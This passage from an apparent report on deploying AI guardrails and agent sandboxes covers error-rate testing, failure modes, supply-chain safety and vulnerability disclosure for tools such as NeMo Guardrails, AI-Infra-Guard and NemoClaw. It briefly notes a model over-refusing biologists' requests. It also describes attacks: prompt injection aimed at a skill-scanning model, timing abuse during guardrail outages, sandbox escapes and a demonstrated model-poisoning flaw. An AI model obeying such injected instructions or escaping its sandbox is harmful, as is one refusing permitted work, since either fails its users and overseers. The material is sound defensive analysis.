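A test that allows no false alarms can also reject a guardrail that meets the limit. A guardrail with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. With 20,000 requests, the airline could accept up to 12 false alarms and still conclude that the rate is below 0.1%, and the same guardrail would pass about 79% of the time. Even with the larger sample, staff need to read only the messages that the guardrail flagged. Measuring recall takes more work, because staff must also look for harmful messages among those it didn't flag.

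The limit on false positives should apply to the whole configuration. Five rails that each wrongly flag 0.2% of messages will together wrongly flag about 1%, unless they make the same mistakes. NVIDIA warns that guardrails are more likely to block safe requests when developers use several together.

### Time-outs and failure behaviour

Suppose the airline's chatbot is available 99.9% of the time and its guardrail 99.5%, and they fail independently. If the guardrail fails closed, customers get answers only when both are working:

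\[
0.999 \times 0.995 \approx 0.994
\]

If the guardrail fails closed, availability falls to about 99.4%, and downtime rises from roughly 9 hours a year to 52. If it fails open, customers notice nothing, but about 5,000 of every 1,000,000 requests go unchecked. Whether the failures are independent matters little here, because however much they overlap, failing closed gives between 99.4% and 99.5% availability, and failing open leaves between 4,000 and 5,000 requests per million unchecked.

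The harm done by those unchecked requests depends on who sends them. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and outages happen at random, the 5,000 include about five harmful ones. A guardrail with 95% recall already misses 50 harmful requests in every million, so failing open increases the number missed by about 10%. That may be acceptable for a rail that filters rude language. But an attacker who notices an outage, or causes one by overloading the guardrail, can send all their harmful requests during it.

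The airline could set different policies for different requests, failing open for questions about baggage and failing closed for anything that pays out money. It could also keep a simpler backup check. If the backup is available 99% of the time and fails independently of the main guardrail, both are down for only about 50 requests in a million, and failing closed on those would do little harm. Independence matters a great deal here because a backup on the same server or cloud account would often fail at the same time as the main guardrail.

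The integrator also has to decide how long to wait for the guardrail's answer. If the time-out is 300 milliseconds and 0.5% of checks take longer than that, the guardrail's effective availability is at most 99.5%, even if its server never goes down. A longer time-out would let some of those checks finish but keep the affected customers waiting. Response times measured in the busiest hour are the best basis for the decision.

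According to NVIDIA, whether a rail in NeMo Guardrails fails open or closed depends on the engine, the rule and the outside service involved. NVIDIA advises integrators to test time-outs, provider errors, malformed results and unavailable dependencies. Maintainers are responsible for documenting the behaviour and choosing safe defaults, but integrators can check it themselves by switching off the guard model in a test environment. Such tests take little effort and would probably have exposed the faults that NVIDIA fixed in version 0.24.0.

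### Controlling who can use the tool and change its rules

The NeMo Guardrails server can hold several configurations at once, and each request can specify which one to use. Red Hat gives the example of a separate configuration for each department. If an airline's customers could set the configuration themselves, they could choose the one with the weakest rules. The library does not check who sent a request, so the airline's own software has to identify the user and pick the configuration.

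Staff also need limits on how they change the tool's rules. NVIDIA's open-source library has no process for approving exceptions, and NVIDIA leaves ownership and review to the integrator's usual systems for managing code. Requiring a second person to approve each change would stop a hurried engineer from loosening a rule alone to silence a complaint.

### What Tencent leaves to its adopters

AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source security scanner from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, leaves even basic access control to the company that installs it. The scanner finds AI servers on a network, looks up their known vulnerabilities and tests how well models resist attack. It also checks agent skills, packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities. Its users include the bank ICBC and the computer maker Lenovo, according to Help Net Security's *AI-Infra-Guard*.

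The developers told Help Net Security in September 2026 that they had designed the tool for a single operator, with "No login, no RBAC". RBAC, or role-based access control, gives different staff different permissions. They recommend putting a reverse proxy, a server that can require a password, in front of the tool and adding firewall rules. Without these protections, the scanner and the access keys for every model it tests are open to anyone who can reach the scanner over the network.

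Tencent's *A.I.G*, the project's introductory page, warns that the tool has no authentication and should not be on a public network. In the June 2026 copy, the warning is inside a folded section headed "More installation options", so someone who followed the quick-start commands might never see it. Cankurt's *AI-Infra-Guard* (2026) reports that the default installation still had no authentication in November.

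OSV's *CVE-2026-5585* (2026) describes a medium-severity vulnerability in version 4.0 of the tool that exposed information to remote users without an account. According to the entry, Tencent did not respond to early contact about it. The recommended proxy would probably have kept those users away from the vulnerable page.

Leaving out a login is reasonable for a program on one engineer's laptop but becomes a problem when a team moves the program to a shared server. Cankurt notes that Tencent has since added standalone command-line scanners, so a company that only wants to check skills may be able to avoid running the web service.

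The adopter also chooses the language model that judges each skill. Yang and colleagues ran the same scanner with nine models and found false-positive rates from 1.20% to 18.67%. The benchmark contains 5,520 cases, but according to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard*, the public scores come from a subset of 556, of which only 166 are harmless. At the published rates, the models wrongly flagged between 2 and 31 of those 166 cases.

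| Judging model | False-positive rate | False alarms among 166 harmless skills | Recall | Misses among 390 risky skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.20% | 2 | 96.41% | 14 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 3.01% | 5 | 96.15% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.63% | 11 | 99.74% | 1 |
| GPT 5.5 | 18.67% | 31 | 98.97% | 4 |

Gemini raised only two false alarms, so its true false-alarm rate could be from about 0.15% to 4.3%. The range for GPT 5.5 is about 13% to 25%, so the gap between the two models is real even though neither figure is precise. Claude Opus 4.6 had fewer false alarms and fewer misses than GPT 5.5, so an adopter can sometimes reduce one kind of error without accepting more of the other.

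GPT 5.5 flagged 417 skills in the test, and 31 of them, or 7%, were harmless. Help Net Security wrote that at the high end nearly one flag in five wastes somebody's time, but it confused the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. That share could be far above one in five in a marketplace where risky skills are rarer than in the test. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026) warns that people who get too many false alarms may start to ignore them.

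A second scanner might not settle the doubtful cases. Tencent Zhuque Lab cites a comparison of three scanning methods on 67,453 skills. Of the skills that at least one method flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one. The methods check for different things, so the disagreement doesn't prove that those flags were wrong.

A malicious skill can target the scanner itself by including instructions aimed at the judging model. According to Yang and colleagues, the scanner never runs the skill and can read only the files in the skill's folder. Tencent's developers also separate the skill's text from the scanner's instructions, which they described to Help Net Security as "a mitigation, not a formal guarantee". An adopter can reduce the remaining risk by giving the scanner its own model keys with a low spending limit.

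One installation method Tencent recommends is a single command that downloads a script from the project's main code branch and runs it immediately. Yang and colleagues list the same pattern among the warning signs their skill scanner searches for. Many legitimate projects install software this way, but the adopter gets whatever is in the repository at that moment.

### Pinned and signed packages

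The integrator is responsible for pinning the package, which means installing one exact version, preferably after comparing the file with a recorded hash (a short string that changes if the file changes). Pinning prevents the next automatic build from bringing a new malicious release into the product, which is how users could have received the compromised Guardrails AI package in 2026.

The maintainer has to sign each release, and the integrator has to verify the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved the file, so verification fails if somebody altered the file after it was signed. Verification doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over the maintainer's release system and signs a malicious version there. Waiting a few days before adopting ordinary releases, but not urgent security fixes, gives other people time to notice such an attack.

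Models need the same treatment as code. Red Hat's sample configuration names a classifier on the model-sharing site Hugging Face without fixing its version, and the server downloads the roughly 750-megabyte model when the first message arrives. In a live service, the first customer would have to wait, and the model could differ from the one the team tested. Keeping an approved copy on the airline's own servers would solve both problems. In its *Security Considerations*, NVIDIA suggests using only signed models from trusted sources.

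NVIDIA advises integrators to version the library, configuration, prompts, custom code and outside models together. Outside models are the hardest to version because a supplier can update a hosted model without changing its name. The guardrail's error rates can then change suddenly, even though the integrator has changed nothing. AI-Infra-Guard's results with nine judging models suggest how large the change could be.

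### Monitoring, logs, rollback and patches

Once the guardrail is live, the integrator has to notice when its behaviour changes. NVIDIA recommends monitoring response times, errors and how often the rails reach each decision. If the share of blocked messages doubles overnight, the cause could be an attack, a new model version or a fare sale that brought new kinds of questions, so staff have to read a sample of the messages. A sudden fall is easier to overlook because customers do not complain about it. The airline can catch some of these failures by sending known test messages through the live guardrail every few minutes and alerting an engineer if the guardrail passes one it should block.

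A log of which rails ran may not be enough to explain an old refusal if the rules have since changed. NVIDIA warns integrators not to assume that every record includes a reason or a policy version, so the airline should add the configuration version to its logs.

Logs create a separate privacy risk. Even if a rail masks a card number before it reaches the model, the number may remain in plain text in the application's logs. NVIDIA's tracing feature leaves out prompts and replies by default, but an engineer who turns on content capture to investigate a fault may forget to turn it off. The server can also save conversations, and NVIDIA warned in the *Server Guide* for version 0.14.0 that the server kept them indefinitely, with no clean-up mechanism. The integrator should decide who may read the logs, store full text only where staff need it, and delete it on a schedule that meets legal requirements.

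Rollback means returning to the previous working version, ideally within minutes. The team should practise rolling back the library, rules and models together before launch, because an old configuration may not work with a new library. Rolling back can also reintroduce a vulnerability that the new version fixed, so where possible, the team should be able to restore the old rules while keeping the newer code.

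Finally, someone at the airline has to see the maintainer's announcement of a fix, test the new version and deploy it. If the plan says only that "the security team" will do this, each member may assume that another is handling it. A named owner with a deputy and a deadline, such as two days for a critical vulnerability, avoids that. Pinning the tool's version makes the owner more important, because the product then doesn't receive fixes automatically.

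### A staged rollout

A staged rollout limits how many customers a mistake can affect. The team should write down the criterion for each stage before that stage starts, because it will be tempted to relax the limits once a launch date is close. The limits in the table are examples for the airline.

| Stage | What happens | Criterion for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of old traffic | The team runs saved messages through the new guardrail | At most 12 false alarms in 20,000 harmless messages, and recall on known attacks no lower than before |
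| Shadow mode | The new guardrail checks live traffic but cannot affect replies | At least 99.5% of checks finish in time over a full week, including the busiest hour |
| Small share of users | The guardrail can block messages from 1% of customers | No clear rise in complaints or abandoned chats compared with other customers, and one successful rollback exercise |
| Full use | The team extends it to 10%, 50% and then all customers | The same limits hold for two weeks before the team retires the old guardrail |

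NeMo Guardrails includes a function that checks messages without generating a new reply, so replaying old conversations takes fairly little compute, although the checks may still call guard models. Replay can't show how customers would react to a refusal, because the people in those conversations were answering the old chatbot.

Shadow mode takes more work with this toolkit because NVIDIA provides no single observe-only switch. The integrator has to write a rail that records its decision without blocking, and keep the old guardrail on in the meantime. The team should test the blocking version separately, since a rail that logs correctly may still fail to stop a message.

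At the third stage, the airline should select customers at random and keep each one in the same group, so that nobody is subject to two sets of rules in one conversation. If the 1% group sends 10,000 requests a day and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, the guardrail will wrongly refuse about ten a day. The team therefore needs more than a day or two of results. It should also look at refusals by topic, because the average can be acceptable even when a small group of customers can hardly use the service, as happened to biologists with Claude Fable 5.

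Attack tests need particular care if the team uses them as a criterion. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test tool that reported many successful attacks on a model, most of which were refusals that repeated the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that default pattern-matching scorers recognise about 90% of real successes but also count about 30% of harmless replies as successes. At those rates, if 5% of attacks on a chatbot succeeded, the test would report 33%. If the team cut the true figure to 1%, the reported figure would fall only to 31%, so a large improvement would look like noise. Reading a random sample of the reported successes would reveal the problem quickly.

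### Three readiness checklists

Several groups have published general checklists for deciding whether software is ready. One is *The ML Test Score* (2017), by Breck and colleagues at Google. It contains 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for automating it. The final score is the lowest of the four category totals, so excellent monitoring can't make up for untested data.

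That scoring rule is still a good idea, and the tests include gradual release and rollback. But the rubric predates LLM chatbots and assumes that a team trains its own model, whereas many integrators download one and never see its training data. It also has no test for attackers who adapt, or for whether traffic gets through when a check breaks.

NASA created technology readiness levels and uses them to describe how close a technology is to working in space. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin et al., 2022) adapts them into ten levels, from basic research to deployment, with a review before a project moves up. The levels suit a laboratory that wants to turn research code into a product, and labeling a release with its level would be more informative than labeling it only "alpha".

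Readiness levels fit open-source safety tools less well, because the maintainer and the integrator each do part of the work of preparing a tool for production. NeMo Guardrails could be near the top of the scale in a company that has tested it for months and near the bottom in one that installed it yesterday. The levels also describe progress through a process without setting a minimum recall, so a guardrail could reach the highest level and still miss a third of attacks.

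The Open Source Security Foundation's Best Practices criteria apply to the maintainer. To earn the basic "passing" badge, a project needs automated tests, a published way to report vulnerabilities and a first response to such reports within 14 days. It also can't leave a vulnerability of medium or higher severity unpatched for more than 60 days after it becomes public. The next badge, silver, requires signed releases. These are worth checking before choosing a tool, although maintainers largely assess themselves. If OSV's account of the AI-Infra-Guard report is accurate, Tencent would have failed the 14-day criterion.

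None of the badge criteria measures how well a safety tool works. A guardrail that never blocked anything could earn the highest badge if its code and documentation were good enough. An integrator could reasonably use the badge criteria to choose a tool and the Google rubric to examine its own service. It would still have to measure the tool's recall on unfamiliar attacks and false positives on its own traffic, and test what happens when the tool fails.

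### What a paid distribution adds

A paid distribution handles some of the operational work. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails Microservice for Production* compares the free library's server with the company's paid microservice. Users of the free server manage its reliability themselves and rely on the open-source community for help. The paid version adds a support contract, an interface for managing configurations, and built-in high availability, which usually means running several copies so that another takes over when one fails. It also requires other parts of NVIDIA's platform, so the buyer has more software to run.

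High availability could matter a lot to the airline. If it raised the guardrail's availability from 99.5% to 99.95%, a system that fails open would leave about 500 requests per million unchecked instead of 5,000. A system that fails closed would be available about 99.85% of the time instead of 99.4%. NVIDIA's comparison gives no availability figure, so a buyer should ask for one in the contract.

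A vendor can handle updates too, but it can't write the airline's threat model or decide which refunds the chatbot may request. It can't supply a reliable error rate in advance either, since NVIDIA acknowledges that no precision, recall or false-positive rate applies to every deployment. The airline would have to budget for its own testing on top of the licence fee.

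## How are security flaws in safety tools reported and fixed?

An integrator can install a fix only after someone has reported the vulnerability to the maintainer and the maintainer has repaired it. The usual procedure is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the problem privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline. Guardrails AI took 71 days to release a fix under this procedure in 2024. NVIDIA issues public advisories even for its alpha software. Private reporting was much less useful in May 2026, when an attacker uploaded a malicious version of the Guardrails AI package.

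### From private report to public advisory

Suppose a researcher discovers that an agent sandbox lets agents read files it should block. If she posts this on social media, attackers will learn about it at the same time as the maintainer and before most users, so she looks for a private contact. Many GitHub projects list one in a file named SECURITY.md, and maintainers can also turn on GitHub's private reporting form. Large companies such as NVIDIA have a product security incident response team that receives reports.

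A report of a security flaw should include enough detail for a stranger to reproduce it: the tool's version, the operating system, the configuration, the steps taken and what an attacker would gain. The maintainer then tries to reproduce the problem, which can be difficult with a sandbox. NemoClaw's file restrictions, for instance, depend on the version of the Linux kernel, so a maintainer with a different kernel might not see the problem. If the problem is real, the maintainer works out which versions have it and looks for the same mistake elsewhere in the code.

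A security fix can be harder to keep secret than to write, because anyone can read it once the maintainer adds it to the public code. GitHub therefore lets maintainers prepare fixes in a private copy. If a maintainer publishes a fix in June but doesn't announce it until August, attackers who notice the change have two months to exploit the flaw before users waiting for the announcement know to update.

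The vulnerability also needs a CVE number. NVIDIA issues these for vulnerabilities in its own products. GitHub issues them for projects it hosts, so a project with two maintainers doesn't have to arrange this itself.

Finally, the maintainer releases the fixed version with an advisory, a notice of which versions have the vulnerability, how severe it is and what users should do. The researcher usually publishes her own account the same day or soon afterwards.

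### Deadlines, and what happens when nobody answers

Two voluntary international standards describe how maintainers should handle reported flaws. ISO/IEC 29147 covers communication with outsiders, such as receiving reports and publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the internal work of investigating a report and developing and testing a fix. Neither sets a deadline for the fix, so people who find flaws set their own.

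The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which mediates between people who find vulnerabilities and software maintainers, normally publishes a vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, gives maintainers 90 days to release a fix. If they do, the team publishes technical details 30 days after the fix. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers, normally allows 120 days.

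These deadlines are flexible. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability, and finders often agree to wait longer. Zero Day Initiative reported a vulnerability in NVIDIA's larger framework for building models on 5 February and published it 160 days later, on 15 July (*NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, 2026). Even a company with a full-time security team can therefore need more than the usual time.

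Waiting to publish a vulnerability is risky because somebody else may find it. Nobody knows the daily chance of that for a given tool, so take an invented rate of 0.5%. An attacker would then have about a 20% chance of finding the vulnerability over 45 days, 36% over 90 and 55% over 160. But publishing before a fix exists reveals it to every attacker at once, so a finder who believes that the maintainer is making progress has good reason to wait.

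If the maintainer doesn't answer, the researcher can try other people on the project and then ask CERT/CC or a national equivalent to help. These organisations normally can't force a maintainer to write a fix. Once the deadline passes, she can publish the problem with a workaround, such as switching off the feature that contains it. If no other organisation will issue a CVE number, she can ask MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE programme. Publishing puts users who miss the news at more risk of attack, but it gives the others a chance to protect themselves.

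### Guardrails AI's 71 days

In 2024 Leo Ring, an intern at the AI security company HiddenLayer, found CVE-2024-45858, the Guardrails AI vulnerability that let a malicious file run an attacker's code. The dates below come from HiddenLayer's *Eval on XML parameters allows arbitrary code execution when loading RAIL file* (2024).

| Date in 2024 | Days since first contact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
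| 8 July | 0 | HiddenLayer contacts several administrators through the project's communication channel |
| 9 July | 1 | HiddenLayer tries one more administrator |
| 16 July | 8 | Guardrails AI asks HiddenLayer to email the report |
| 6 September | 60 | HiddenLayer makes a final attempt before its disclosure date; Guardrails AI replies and asks how best to handle the matter |
| 9 September | 63 | HiddenLayer answers its questions |
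| 16 September | 70 | Guardrails AI confirms that it will release the fix the next day |
| 17 September | 71 | Guardrails AI releases the fix in version 0.5.10 |
| 18 September | 72 | HiddenLayer publishes its advisory |

The longest delay was between 16 July and 6 September, when HiddenLayer records no contact. Those 52 days were nearly three quarters of the time to the fix. HiddenLayer doesn't say when it emailed the report. If it did so on 16 July, Guardrails AI left a serious report unanswered for seven weeks. If HiddenLayer sent it late, or the email got lost, the two companies share the blame. Either way, a reminder in early August might have brought the fix forward by a month.

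It took the first eight days to find the right address, which a line in the project's repository could have supplied. The repair seems to have been quick, as Guardrails AI released it eight days after HiddenLayer answered its questions. Guardrails AI had to ask how to handle the matter, which suggests that it had no settled procedure.

The maintainers had recently fixed another vulnerability in the same file format. GitLab's *CVE-2024-6961* (2024), published on 21 July, describes a medium-severity problem that could leak the contents of internal files to an attacker. Version 0.5.0 fixed it, but HiddenLayer found that this version still had the code-execution vulnerability. A wider review of how the software read these files might have found both.

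HiddenLayer's deadline probably helped, since Guardrails AI replied on the day of the final attempt. A strict 45-day limit from first contact would have meant publishing on 22 August, 26 days before the fix. HiddenLayer waited longer than that, but it published an example of the attack only a day after the fix was released. Attackers could already have studied the change in the public code, so a long delay would have achieved little, but a week would have given integrators time to test the new version.

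The published details also differ in ways that matter to users. HiddenLayer lists versions 0.2.9 to 0.5.0 as vulnerable, whereas OSV lists every release up to 0.5.9. An integrator using version 0.5.5 could have read HiddenLayer's advisory and wrongly concluded that it was safe. OSV's written description says "up to 0.5.10", which is ambiguous, but its machine-readable data gives the range as

\[
0.2.9 \le \text{version} < 0.5.10
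\]

HiddenLayer scored the vulnerability 7.8, while OSV's entry lists it as 8.8 under the same version of CVSS. The scores differ only because HiddenLayer classified the attack as local, since the victim opens the file on her own computer, and OSV's entry lists it as a network attack. Both choices are defensible, but they can change how quickly a company fixes the flaw. A company that patches everything above 8.0 immediately and the rest at the end of the month would patch it immediately under OSV's score but wait under HiddenLayer's.

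OSV's entry comes from a database of vulnerabilities in Python packages. The database did not include this vulnerability until 7 July 2026, almost 22 months after HiddenLayer published it. A company whose scanner relied only on that database could have kept using a vulnerable version without a warning. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* lists the vulnerability under 2024.

### NVIDIA's advisories for NemoClaw and OpenShell

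NVIDIA disclosed vulnerabilities in NemoClaw on 28 April 2026, six weeks after launching it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24222* (2026) describes one as an exposure of sensitive system information, with a severity score of 8.6. An attacker could obtain host computer settings that the sandbox should have withheld, where developers often store passwords and access keys. NVIDIA fixed the vulnerability in version 0.0.18.

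Cybersecurity Help's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) in NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) covers CVE-2026-24231, a medium-severity vulnerability. In SSRF, an attacker makes someone else's software send requests, which in this case could leak information.

NVIDIA did not say who found CVE-2026-24222, and the dates in the CVE record don't show when the company learned of the flaw. NVIDIA reserved the number on 21 January, nearly eight weeks before it published NemoClaw, presumably as part of a batch for future use.

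On 25 August NVIDIA published a much larger bulletin. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports 18 vulnerabilities. Six were in OpenShell, the software that enforces NemoClaw's limits, and the other 12 were in NemoClaw. Two of the OpenShell vulnerabilities scored 9.9.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) describes a sandbox escape in OpenShell, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026) describes an incomplete list of disallowed inputs in the part that sets up its sandboxes. Either flaw could let an attacker run code, gain higher privileges and read or change data. Both flaws affected OpenShell for Linux up to version 0.0.33.

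Details of some of the others are also public. NVD's *CVE-2026-65091* (2026), an entry in a US government database, covers command injection by a malicious gateway. OpenShell manages its sandboxes through the gateway. *NVIDIA NemoClaw InstaExec* (2026), from stack.watch, covers CVE-2026-65081, which could cause NemoClaw's installation process to run untrusted code.

| CVE | Tool | Class | Possible effect | Severity |
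|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24222 | NemoClaw | Exposure of system information | Leak of the host's settings | 8.6, high |
| CVE-2026-65093 | OpenShell | Uncontrolled search path | Sandbox escape and code execution | 9.9, critical |
| CVE-2026-65083 | OpenShell | Incomplete list of disallowed inputs | Code execution and higher privileges | 9.9, critical |
| CVE-2026-65091 | OpenShell | Command injection | Code execution and changes to data | High |
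| CVE-2026-65092 | OpenShell | Path traversal | Evasion of a network policy | High |
| CVE-2026-65105 | NemoClaw | Missing authentication | Control of the local model server | 8.1, high |

Scores as high as 9.9 are to be expected for a serious hole in a sandbox, because CVSS adds points when damage spreads beyond the faulty component. For such cases, version 3.1 of the scale uses

\[
\text{score} = \min\bigl(1.08\,(I + E),\ 10\bigr), \text{ rounded up to one decimal}
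\]

Here \(I\) measures the harm and \(E\) measures how easy the attack is. With \(I = 6.05\) and \(E = 3.11\), the OpenShell vulnerabilities score 9.9. If the damage had stayed inside the faulty component, they would have scored 8.8 for the same harm and level of access. The score doesn't include how many people use the software, so a sandbox for a single developer can have the same score as a program on a million servers.

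### Who reported them?

NVIDIA's records for the two vulnerabilities rated 9.9 don't list a finder, so NVIDIA's own engineers may have found them. NVIDIA reserved both CVE numbers on 21 July, but outsiders can't assume the flaws were reported that day, as the January reservation for NemoClaw shows.

Itach and Luz (2026), who found CVE-2026-65105, write in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* that their company, Oasis Security, reported all its findings to NVIDIA before publication. They don't give the date of the report, so readers can't calculate how long NVIDIA took. They published on 25 August, the same day as NVIDIA's bulletin.

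The vulnerability affected users who ran the agent's model on their own computer with Ollama, a separate open-source program. Itach and Luz found that an outsider could take full control of the Ollama server because NemoClaw's setup disabled one of Ollama's defences. In SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026), a security manager at Black Duck, a software testing company, said that Ollama had strengthened its protection against this type of attack in 2024. He added that NemoClaw's current design refuses the unsafe setup in the configurations it covers. Someone who finds a flaw like this may have to contact more than one project to learn which should change its code.

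NVIDIA and the researchers, Itach and Luz, described the possible harm differently. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that NVIDIA listed information disclosure and denial of service (making a service unavailable). Itach and Luz thought the worst effect was that an attacker could secretly change how the model behaved in every later conversation, which they demonstrated.

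NVIDIA's score of 8.1 is what the CVSS formula gives for a high risk of leaks and outages and no risk of tampering. Rating tampering as high too would raise the score to 8.8. The researchers had shown tampering, so NVIDIA's description seems too narrow. Oasis Security sells security for AI agents, so it had a commercial interest in emphasising the danger, but NVIDIA still left out an effect that users needed to check for. Someone worried only about leaks and outages might install the update and keep using a model that an attacker had already altered.

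### Affected and fixed in the same version

NVIDIA listed versions 0 through 0.0.25 of NemoClaw as affected by CVE-2026-65105, but also linked the fix to version 0.0.25. eSecurity Planet advised administrators to check for commit f06796ff3 (a commit is a recorded change to a project's code) instead of relying on the version number.

There are two likely explanations. NVIDIA may have kept the version number 0.0.25 while changing the code, so copies with and without the fix would have the same number. Or somebody may have written "through 0.0.25" when they meant "before 0.0.25".

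The difference matters to companies that scan their software automatically, because a scanner that treats 0.0.25 as affected will flag copies that already have the fix, while one that treats it as fixed may approve a vulnerable copy. Developers who installed NemoClaw from its repository can use Git, which records the commits, to check whether their copy includes the fix. For everyone else, the simplest solution is to install a later version. NVIDIA could have prevented the problem by giving the fixed code a new version number, which is easy even in an alpha.

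### Does an alpha label remove the need for advisories?

NVIDIA's behaviour suggests that it doesn't think alpha software is exempt from formal vulnerability reporting. It still labelled NemoClaw as alpha in May 2026, between the two bulletins, but it gave the vulnerabilities CVE numbers, scored them and told users which versions to install.

Governments also circulated the warnings. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) appeared within a week of the April disclosure. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) came a day after the August bulletin. The Centre encouraged users to apply any necessary updates and listed NemoClaw and OpenShell alongside NVIDIA's finished products.

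There is a case for not writing a security advisory for every flaw in an alpha release. The software may change every few days, and its developers have already told people to expect faults. Writing advisories takes time away from fixing other flaws and adds to the large number of notices that security teams have to read. Many small projects just mention fixes in their release notes.

But users can't learn from a general warning what to do about a particular vulnerability. Someone whose sandbox might have exposed her passwords has to change them, and she won't know this unless the maintainer tells her. Installing the next version fixes the flaw but doesn't make a stolen password safe again. This applies even to people who followed the warning and used NemoClaw only for experiments, if an experiment involved a real account.

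An alpha label could reasonably excuse a maintainer from repairing old versions or promising a fix within a set number of days. Telling users about a serious vulnerability is a smaller commitment, and it matters more for a sandbox than for most software because people install a sandbox to run programs they don't trust.

NVIDIA has a paid security team, so how it handles security flaws is weak evidence of what volunteers should do. It also hopes to sell hardware alongside OpenShell, and would have trouble explaining to buyers why it hadn't disclosed a sandbox escape.

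### The malicious Guardrails AI package

MITRE's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026) states that an attacker uploaded version 0.10.1 to PyPI at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May 2026. The attack did not depend on a mistake in Guardrails AI's code. Security researchers identified the malicious version within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project so that people could not install it. The CVE record, CVE-2026-45758, gives the attack a severity score of 9.6.

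Guardrails AI said that anyone who had installed version 0.10.1 from PyPI on 11 May might be affected. That was the date in California, where 6 p.m. on 11 May is 1 a.m. on 12 May in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which many servers use for their logs. An engineer who searched only the 11 May entries in a UTC log would have found no trace of the malicious package, even if it had been installed. Searching for the version number would have avoided this problem.

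It is unclear how the attacker was able to publish under the project's name. OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), which reproduces the maintainers' advisory, gives no cause. GitLab lists a second entry about malware in the package, with a title that attributes it to the takeover of a PyPI account. However, its text describes a compromised account on npm, which distributes JavaScript packages, and an attack on charting software on 19 May. Somebody may have copied the text from a different incident. A stolen account is a plausible cause, but this entry is poor evidence for it.

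The number of victims is also unknown. Guardrails AI reported that its own servers had received no requests from the malicious version and that its logs contained no evidence of anyone taking user data through its systems. This offers some reassurance to customers of its hosted services, but it is little evidence about the computers where people installed the package, because the code would probably send stolen passwords straight to the attacker.

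The maintainers told users to return to version 0.10.0. During the quarantine, users had to get that version from GitHub because PyPI had blocked the safe releases along with the malicious one. The maintainers also told anyone who had installed 0.10.1 to treat the computer as potentially compromised, replace every password and access key on it, and check their GitHub account for unauthorised changes. Guardrails AI planned to cancel all access keys for two of its hosted services at 2 p.m. Pacific time on 13 May, about 44 hours after the upload.

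The official records came later:

| Time since upload | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 2 hours | Researchers identify the malicious package |
| About 30 hours | GitHub reserves a CVE number |
| Nearly 8 days | GitHub adds the advisory to its reviewed database |
| Nearly 25 days | The CVE record appears |

The advisory still gave customers a deadline of 13 May to replace their access keys when it reached GitHub's reviewed database on 19 May. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-206* (2026), the entry in the Python database, appeared on 5 June, less than an hour after the CVE record. By then the maintainers had released a safe version, 0.10.2. A company that waited for a CVE record before acting would have given the attacker more than three weeks to use any stolen passwords.

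### Why private reporting fits an attack poorly

A private report is useful because it hides a vulnerability from attackers while the maintainer fixes it. In this case the attacker had written the malicious code, so a private report would have hidden it only from the victims. A 45-day wait would have been far longer than the two hours researchers needed to find the package.

The maintainer may also be the wrong person to tell first. The attack began at 6 p.m. in California, when a small team could easily have gone home. An attacker who had taken over a maintainer's account might also have been able to read or delete the report. PyPI can block a package whether or not the maintainer answers, so whoever discovers the attack should contact PyPI immediately and warn the public as soon as possible. Private discussion is still useful afterwards, when the maintainers are trying to learn how the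 attacker got in and don't want to reveal what they know.

CVE records were also designed mainly for accidental mistakes. The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds a note to many records on whether attackers are exploiting the vulnerability. According to MITRE, CISA entered "none" for this package on 8 June, which means it had no evidence of active exploitation. That would be a reason to worry less about an ordinary vulnerability, but this upload was itself an attack. A security team that prioritized by this field could have put the package near the bottom of its list.

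### Reporting to small maintainers in 2026

On 12 May, within a day or so of the attack, another serious vulnerability in Guardrails AI became public. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026) describes a code-injection flaw in how the framework installs validators from Guardrails Hub, the company's catalogue. Someone able to publish a malicious validator there could run code on the computer of anyone who installed it. GitLab rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 and, as of 14 June, listed no solution.

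The entry covers versions up to 0.6.7, although the project had already reached 0.10. Guardrails AI may have removed the problem in a later version, or the finder may not have tested later versions. The entry doesn't record whether anyone told the maintainers before publication. Its score is also based on the attack needing no action by the victim, even though the victim has to install a malicious validator. Correcting that input alone would lower the score to 8.8.

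A large company can assign someone to handle this. At a small one, the same few people may be replacing access keys, answering worried customers and trying to restore the package on PyPI. Meanwhile, customers' scanners report a critical vulnerability with no fix, and each customer may write to ask about it.

Language models have also made work harder for small maintainers, because anyone can now produce a convincing vulnerability report in minutes. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. He ended the project's bug bounty at the end of January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many of them machine-generated. He wrote that the share of genuine reports had fallen from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025.

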